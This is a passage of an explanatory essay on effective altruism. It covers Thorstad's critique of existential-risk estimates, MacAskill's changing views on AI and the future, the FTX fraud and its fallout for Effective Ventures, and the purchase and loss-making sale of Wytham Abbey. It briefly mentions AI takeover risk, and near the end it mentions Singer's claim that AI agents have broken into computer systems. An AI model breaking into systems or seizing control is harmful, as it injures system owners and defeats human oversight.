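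*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) re-examines a well-known estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They considered spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1 per cent, and one of their models gave a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life saved. They left out every other way humanity might die out. If the total risk is 20 per cent a century, Thorstad puts the cost at $7,100 to $20,000 per year of life saved, compared with his benchmark of about $100 for the best global health charities. If the total risk is 1 per cent, the cost stays at $18 to $50, so the case for the programme is stronger for people who think the total risk is low.

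This criticism has one large gap. In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that advanced AI ends the dangerous period, for example by putting a single body in control of every risk, because he thought the question too hard to settle in one paper. For people who worry about AI, this is close to the main scenario. It also resembles lock-in, since whatever fixes a civilisation's values might also keep it safe.

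Even a small chance of lasting safety changes the result. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that after two dangerous centuries the risk falls to one in a million per century. Cutting today's risk by a tenth would then be worth about 160 centuries on average, almost all of it from that one scenario. I don't think Thorstad has refuted the case for reducing existential risk, but his argument means that longtermists have to defend a forecast of future safety as well as one of present danger.

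### Who pays

Setiya argues that utilitarians, who try to maximise total wellbeing, would let a million people die today if they could instead lower the probability of extinction by one in a million. With 8 trillion lives at stake, that reduction saves 8 million on average. He adds that effective altruists need not be utilitarians and that their altruism respects other people's rights. *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*, a review in The New Republic, charges MacAskill with demanding growth and technological progress "even at great cost". Christine Emba of the Washington Post complained that people who do not yet exist are convenient to help because they can't criticise or interfere.

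MacAskill replies that the same action can often help both present and future people. Air pollution from fossil fuels kills about 3.6 million people a year, so he thinks the health benefits alone justify switching quickly to clean energy. This argument works for clean energy, but money spent on AI safety research can't also buy bednets. Whether that research helps people alive today depends, as with Ord's estimates, on how large and how close the risk is.

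### From survival to flourishing

MacAskill's answer to that question has changed. In 2022 he thought stagnation was more likely than explosive growth this century. In 2025 he and Fin Moorhouse published "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion", about AI that could do enough research to fit a century of technological progress into a decade or less. They wanted people to start preparing at once for new weapons and AI-backed dictatorships, as well as for AI with the wrong goals. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill complained that we are heading for a world with trillions of AI beings and no vision of how to live with them. He said that, as a moral philosopher, he had "no clue" what a good society of that kind would look like.

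His best guess in 2025 was that once AI could do all AI research, one year would bring three to five years of progress at current rates, though he saw a 10 to 20 per cent chance of a much larger jump. He called the risk of AI takeover high but not extremely high, somewhere between 1 and 40 per cent. The old estimate of 3 per cent is near the bottom of that range.

The larger change concerns what to work on. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays from Forethought, MacAskill puts our chance of surviving this century above 80 per cent, but expects a surviving civilisation to achieve less than 10 per cent of the value of the best feasible future. If the figures are exactly 80 and 10 per cent, the expected value of the future is 8 per cent of the best. Making survival certain would raise that to 10 per cent. Doubling the value of the futures in which we survive would raise it to 16 per cent,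 a gain four times as large.

The argument depends almost entirely on the 10 per cent figure, which is harder to check than an estimate of extinction risk. MacAskill has to assume that a free, peaceful and prosperous world might still miss most of the value that is possible. Someone who thinks such a world would be nearly as good as possible, and that we are likely to reach it, should prioritise preventing extinction. Even if the future could be much better, doubling its quality may be much harder than lowering the chance of a pandemic.

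MacAskill thinks that making AI systems do what their owners want would solve only part of the problem. He expects people to mismanage the future even if they achieve this, because the owners could still use the systems to lock in bad values.

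## The FTX collapse and the purchase of Wytham Abbey

In 2022 Effective Ventures, the charity that grew out of the first Oxford groups, took money from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder is now in prison for fraud. That year the charity also bought Wytham Abbey, a manor house outside Oxford, for £14.9 million, using money from Open Philanthropy, not FTX. The controversies over the FTX money and the house broke within weeks of each other and are easy to confuse.

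### From a lunch in Boston to the Future Fund

MacAskill told the podcaster Spencer Greenberg, in *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?* (2024), that he met Sam Bankman-Fried in 2012, while giving talks on careers for 80,000 Hours. TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* dates their first meeting to 2013. Bankman-Fried was a student at MIT, and his parents, both law professors at Stanford, had brought him up to judge actions by their consequences. They had lunch and talked about earning to give, though Bankman-Fried was also considering politics and journalism. Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm that invested in FTX, placed the lunch at a café outside Harvard Square.

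About six months later they met again at a vegan conference. By then Bankman-Fried had found an internship at Jane Street, a trading firm. This impressed MacAskill, who was used to people agreeing with him and then doing nothing. Bankman-Fried later worked there, and MacAskill thinks he may have given away about half his pay. Most of the donations went to animal welfare, his main cause at the time, and some went to 80,000 Hours and CEA. According to Wiblin, Bankman-Fried took the Giving What We Can pledge in 2016.

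In the autumn of 2017 Bankman-Fried left to start Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm, with Tara Mac Aulay, a former chief executive of CEA. They planned to give half the profits to effective altruist causes. Two donors to the movement supplied the early money. Luke Ding invested $6 million, and Jaan Tallinn lent the firm $110 million in the cryptocurrency Ether. Bankman-Fried opened FTX in the spring of 2019, and by the end of 2021 it was valued at $40 billion.

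Bankman-Fried put Beckstead in charge of his foundation that year, and in January 2022 MacAskill became an unpaid, part-time adviser. Bankman-Fried wanted to call everything the FTX Foundation. MacAskill thought it unwise to tie a charity to a crypto company and pushed for a separate name, so the branch that worked on existential risk became the Future Fund. Its staff held an open call for applications, gave other people budgets to make grants with, and tried to start projects that could use very large sums. MacAskill advised them on how much to spend on AI, pandemics and nuclear war.

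In less than nine months the Future Fund gave away more than $160 million. About a fifth of this went to organisations connected to MacAskill: $17.9 million to Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors; $13.9 million to CEA; and $1.2 million to the Global Priorities Institute.

### Bankruptcy, prison and appeal

In early November 2022 someone leaked Alameda's balance sheet, and FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their money. An exchange is supposed to keep its customers' deposits, unlike a bank, which lends them out and can run short in a panic. FTX could not pay because Bankman-Fried had moved billions of dollars of customers' money to Alameda. The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion, according to *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's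 fraud conviction* (Neumeister, 2026).

A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024. He appealed, arguing that the judge had wrongly excluded evidence that his investments were sound and customers would get their money back. A federal appeals court rejected this argument in June 2026. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026) quotes the court's reasoning that he had defrauded his customers as soon as he transferred their money, however strongly he believed he might return it. He applied for a presidential pardon the same week, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026).

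Some people blame the collapse on the movement's way of thinking about risk. In an interview, Bankman-Fried more or less said he would bet the whole world on a gamble with a slightly positive expected value. If each bet has a 51 per cent chance of doubling everything and a 49 per cent chance of losing it all, ten bets in a row raise the expected value by 22 per cent. But the chance of winning all ten is about 1 in 840, and anyone who keeps betting will almost certainly end up with nothing.

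MacAskill doubts that Bankman-Fried decided to commit fraud by weighing its costs and benefits. The fraud did enormous harm, so it was a terrible bet even for a utilitarian, and no spreadsheet of its costs and benefits emerged at the trial. He also cites Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School, who found that white-collar criminals seldom make such calculations and often don't think of their actions as fraud. But MacAskill does worry that Bankman-Fried paid too little attention to what could go wrong, and that doing good may have made him feel entitled to do wrong. Both are compatible with Soltes's findings because neither requires a calculation, and a movement that admires big bets could encourage either.

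### What the leaders had heard

In March 2023 TIME reported that at least three people had warned MacAskill about Bankman-Fried in 2018 and 2019, and that Beckstead and Karnofsky had heard warnings too. Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* had covered the same period a few months earlier.

The warnings came out of a revolt at Alameda in April 2018, when four executives called Bankman-Fried to a meeting in Berkeley and offered to buy him out. They had prepared a document accusing him of "gross negligence", misreporting numbers and failing to tell investors about poor results. He left without saying anything and came back the next day to refuse. The management team resigned, along with about half of the 30 employees. Naia Bouscal, an engineer there, told TIME that the firm had no clear record of its trades and did not know how much money it had. According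 to TIME's sources, Mac Aulay and others told the movement's leaders that Bankman-Fried was dishonest and had inappropriate relationships with subordinates. None of them say they warned of specific crimes. In *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*, an early Alameda employee points out that people who left before FTX existed could not have known first-hand about its improper dealings with Alameda.

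MacAskill could not answer at first, because lawyers investigating for Effective Ventures did not want him to speak. He later wrote in *Personal reflections on FTX* (MacAskill, 2024) that he had heard about the dispute only afterwards, mostly from people who had left or cut their investment. They called Bankman-Fried reckless, bad at managing conflict and always keen to double down, and they expected Alameda to fail. Alameda and FTX then did extremely well, and leading venture capital firms invested. The investor most involved in the dispute had kept some money in Alameda. Some of those who had left traded on FTX, and one kept most of his life savings there. MacAskill concluded that the critics had been wrong or that Bankman-Fried had matured. Several people who left in 2018 checked this account and told him it was accurate.

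Bouscal also told TIME that MacAskill had "basically threatened" Mac Aulay in a phone call. MacAskill says he contacted the person concerned, who agreed that the conversation had been heated but did not think he had meant to intimidate her. He remembers the call being about something other than Alameda.

Readers of MacAskill's post noticed that the complaints he listed were all about business, while TIME's sources stressed ethics. Others thought it meant little that former critics had reconciled with FTX, since good relations with the company gave them access to its money. In November 2021, one reader had estimated a 10 per cent annual chance that customers would lose their funds, but was thinking of hackers and bad investments, not fraud.

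The critics had predicted that Alameda would fail, and had also said that Bankman-Fried could not be trusted. His later profits counted against the prediction but did not show that he was honest, and prosecutors date the fraud to 2019, so some of the success that reassured people was fraudulent. It would be unfair to expect MacAskill to have spotted a crime that professional investors missed, but he also vouched for Bankman-Fried. When Elon Musk was buying Twitter in 2022, MacAskill offered to introduce the two men, and replied "Very much so!" when Musk asked if he vouched for Bankman-Fried.

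### The Charity Commission's inquiry

Beckstead and MacAskill were also trustees of Effective Ventures, a charity that received money from the foundation that Beckstead led and MacAskill advised. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, opened an inquiry into Effective Ventures in December 2022 and closed it in May 2024.

The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) praises what the other trustees did after the collapse. They kept Beckstead and MacAskill out of decisions about FTX, set its money aside and took legal advice. The Commission was more critical of how the charity had worked before. Until October 2022, new trustees did not have to declare possible conflicts of interest, and trustees had no training in recognising them. The charity did not always follow its financial policies and had no dedicated finance team until 2022. Its income tripled to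 £55.7 million in the year to June 2022, according to Civil Society's *Charity agrees to repay millions to failed US crypto platform’s estate* (2024).

It was not always clear whether Beckstead and MacAskill were acting for the charity or for FTX's foundation. But the Charity Commission (2024) found no evidence that any trustee had acted improperly or that the charity had mismanaged a conflict of interest. Both men resigned as trustees during the inquiry. In its response, Effective Ventures (2024) emphasised the finding that its trustees had "acted diligently and quickly".

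The Commission reported that the charity had returned $4,246,503 to the FTX estate, which collects money for FTX's creditors. Other reports give $26.8 million. Effective Ventures was two charities, one British and one American, and the Commission regulates only the British one. When Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, publicly asked about the difference, he was told that the American charity had repaid $22.54 million, bringing the total to $26.79 million. That is everything both charities received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The American charity had also received about $2.7 million in 2018 and 2019, which the estate agreed not to pursue.

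The lawyers Effective Ventures hired found no evidence that anyone there had known about the fraud. The charity has not published their findings in detail, partly to protect people who spoke in confidence, so outsiders cannot check what the lawyers learned about the earlier warnings.

### A manor house for workshops

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had resigned from FHI the summer before, had the idea of buying a venue and raised the money for it. He was also a trustee of Effective Ventures, which agreed to own the building and employ the staff. Open Philanthropy gave £17 million, according to Civil Society's *Crypto-backed charity plans closure and £17m Oxford property sale* (2024).

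Cotton-Barratt's model was Oberwolfach, a mathematics centre in Germany where he had attended some of the best workshops of his doctorate. He expected a permanent venue near Oxford to lead to many workshops that would not otherwise happen, because researchers want to think about ideas rather than book hotels. For events that would happen anyway, he estimated that the house would cost either slightly more than renting venues or moderately less. The charity could also sell the house if the experiment failed.

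He visited the only three country houses he could find for sale with at least 20 bedrooms and within about 50 minutes of Oxford. The two besides Wytham cost about £6 million and £9 million, but needed building work that would have taken years and cost millions more. Wytham was bigger and had several rooms that could each hold more than 40 people.

Most effective altruists heard about the house in December 2022, when critics mentioned it on Twitter. FTX had just collapsed, and a building from 1480 was easy to mock as a castle. Some complaints were about appearances, but the better ones were about cost. Cotton-Barratt had explained why venues are useful without saying how much good the workshops would do, and his explanation would have applied equally to a house at ten times the price. People who had taken Ord's essay on cost-effectiveness seriously wanted to see how Wytham compared with other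 ways to spend the money.

Some defenders pointed out that the charity could not have spent the money on anything else, because the donor had given it for this purpose. But the donor, Open Philanthropy, could have funded something different.

### Selling at a loss

In 2024 Open Philanthropy reviewed the project and asked Effective Ventures to sell the abbey, as their agreement allowed. Effective Ventures announced the closure that spring, around the time FHI closed for unrelated reasons.

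The reviewer considered how much the house saved on events that would have happened anyway, how many extra events it made possible, and whether the setting improved them. Running the house cost more than these benefits were worth to Open Philanthropy. It would have comfortably met the standard Open Philanthropy used before November 2022. When Open Philanthropy approved the grant, FTX was promising huge sums for work on catastrophic risks, so Open Philanthropy could afford to fund less promising projects. Open Philanthropy raised its standard after FTX collapsed. FTX did not pay for Wytham Abbey, but the expectation of its money helps explain both the purchase and the sale.

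The reviewer counted bad publicity among the ten most important considerations but not the top three. Alexander Berger, who ran Open Philanthropy, later put more weight on it. He regretted not objecting to the purchase at the time, because the house had become a symbol of hypocrisy and harmed people who had nothing to do with it.

The house went on the market at £15 million. The charity later cut the price on its agents' advice, and the sale went through in November 2025. The following February, Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026) reported from the accounts that the house had sold for £5.95 million, about what the cheapest of the three houses would originally have cost.

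The loss can be compared with GiveWell's results, which Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, gives as $1.4 billion for more than 340,000 lives:

- £14.9 million − £5.95 million = £8.95 million, or 60 per cent of the price
- £8.95 million at $1.31 to the pound = about $11.7 million
- $1.4 billion ÷ 340,000 = about $4,100 for each life
- $11.7 million ÷ $4,100 = about 2,800 lives

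This account of the project is incomplete. Including staff, repairs and the cost of selling would make the loss larger, and Cotton-Barratt later said that he had underestimated staff and repair costs. Including the rent that other groups saved would make it smaller, as would the value of any workshops that would not have happened elsewhere, though that value is very hard to estimate. The money came from a budget for catastrophic risks, so without Wytham it would probably have gone to other work on those risks rather than to bednets.

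If owning a house costs roughly 5 per cent of its price each year, Wytham Abbey cost about £745,000 a year, or about £37,000 per event if it hosted 20 a year. Putting up 25 people in Oxford for four nights might cost about £15,000. To justify its price, the house therefore had to make workshops much better or allow ones that would not otherwise have happened.

Some effective altruists thought that selling Wytham Abbey was the mistake. They predicted that the house would stand empty for years or sell at a huge loss, and they suspected that Open Philanthropy cared more about its reputation than about doing good. Cotton-Barratt guessed that keeping the house might look unwise by 2026 but wise by the early 2030s. Others replied that a bad reputation puts off donors and recruits, which makes it harder to do good.

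The sceptics were right about the price, but selling could still have been right. By 2025 the charity could not get the £8.95 million back by keeping the house. It had to decide whether the house was a better use of £5.95 million than anything else it could fund. At that price the same 5 per cent rule gives about £15,000 an event, roughly the cost of putting people up elsewhere, so the case for keeping the house was stronger than the case for buying it had been. But the lower price did not reduce the cost of repairing the listed building, and the charity would have needed someone to pay for the repairs.

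Effective Ventures first said the proceeds would go to high-impact charities. It later said it would spend some of the money on its own general costs, and that it considered itself a high-impact charity.

### Critics and defenders in 2026

By the autumn of 2026, both the American right and left were attacking effective altruists. Donald Trump's administration blamed them for spreading fear of AI, and the Department of War posted that it was focused on "Americanism, not effective altruism". On the left, Futrelle (2026) argued in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* that the movement had far worse faults than the one Trump complained about. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) accused it of giving technology billionaires a justification for hoarding wealth. Scharpf (2026) pointed out in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*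 that effective altruists had not invented cost-effective philanthropy; development economists had developed it earlier.

In Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), Jacob Davis accepts that bednets are a good use of money but thinks the movement now mostly supports a small, privileged community around the technology industry. He reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, granted about $840 million in 2025. Nearly $490 million (58 per cent) went to long-term and existential risks, mainly AI safety, and about $150 million (18 per cent) went to global health and development. Davis also points out that Manifund, a fundraising body in the movement, recently hired Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and pleaded guilty to fraud.

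These figures show which causes are funded, but not who receives the money. If AI safety research works, it helps everyone, even if effective altruists are paid to do it. To show that the money circulates among members, Davis would need to measure how much goes to existing members and how much of their work is useful to anyone else. Wytham Abbey fits his criticism better than most AI research does, because effective altruists were its main users.

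Singer's newsletter published a defence in October. The site lists Suzi Jamil as the author, but the post is written in the first person as Singer and describes his 1972 essay as his own. Singer relies on GiveWell's figure of 340,000 lives, and says that the movement has done more for people in poor countries than its attackers have. He adds that effective altruists were warning about AI a decade ago, and that AI agents have since broken into computer systems, as they feared. GiveWell's results are good evidence against the claim that effective altruists do nothing for the poor. Davis's objection, however, is to how a different organisation spends its money, and Davis wants more of that money to go to the charities that GiveWell recommends.

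In November 2023 the trustees of Effective Ventures decided to turn its projects into independent organisations and then wind the charity down, in 2025 or later. By February 2026 they had reported significant progress and expected to finish separating the projects within a year. They now expect to wind the charity down in 2026 or later. Civil Society reported that the charity's income fell from £31.7 million to £12.1 million in the year to June 2025, while its spending rose to £37.5 million.
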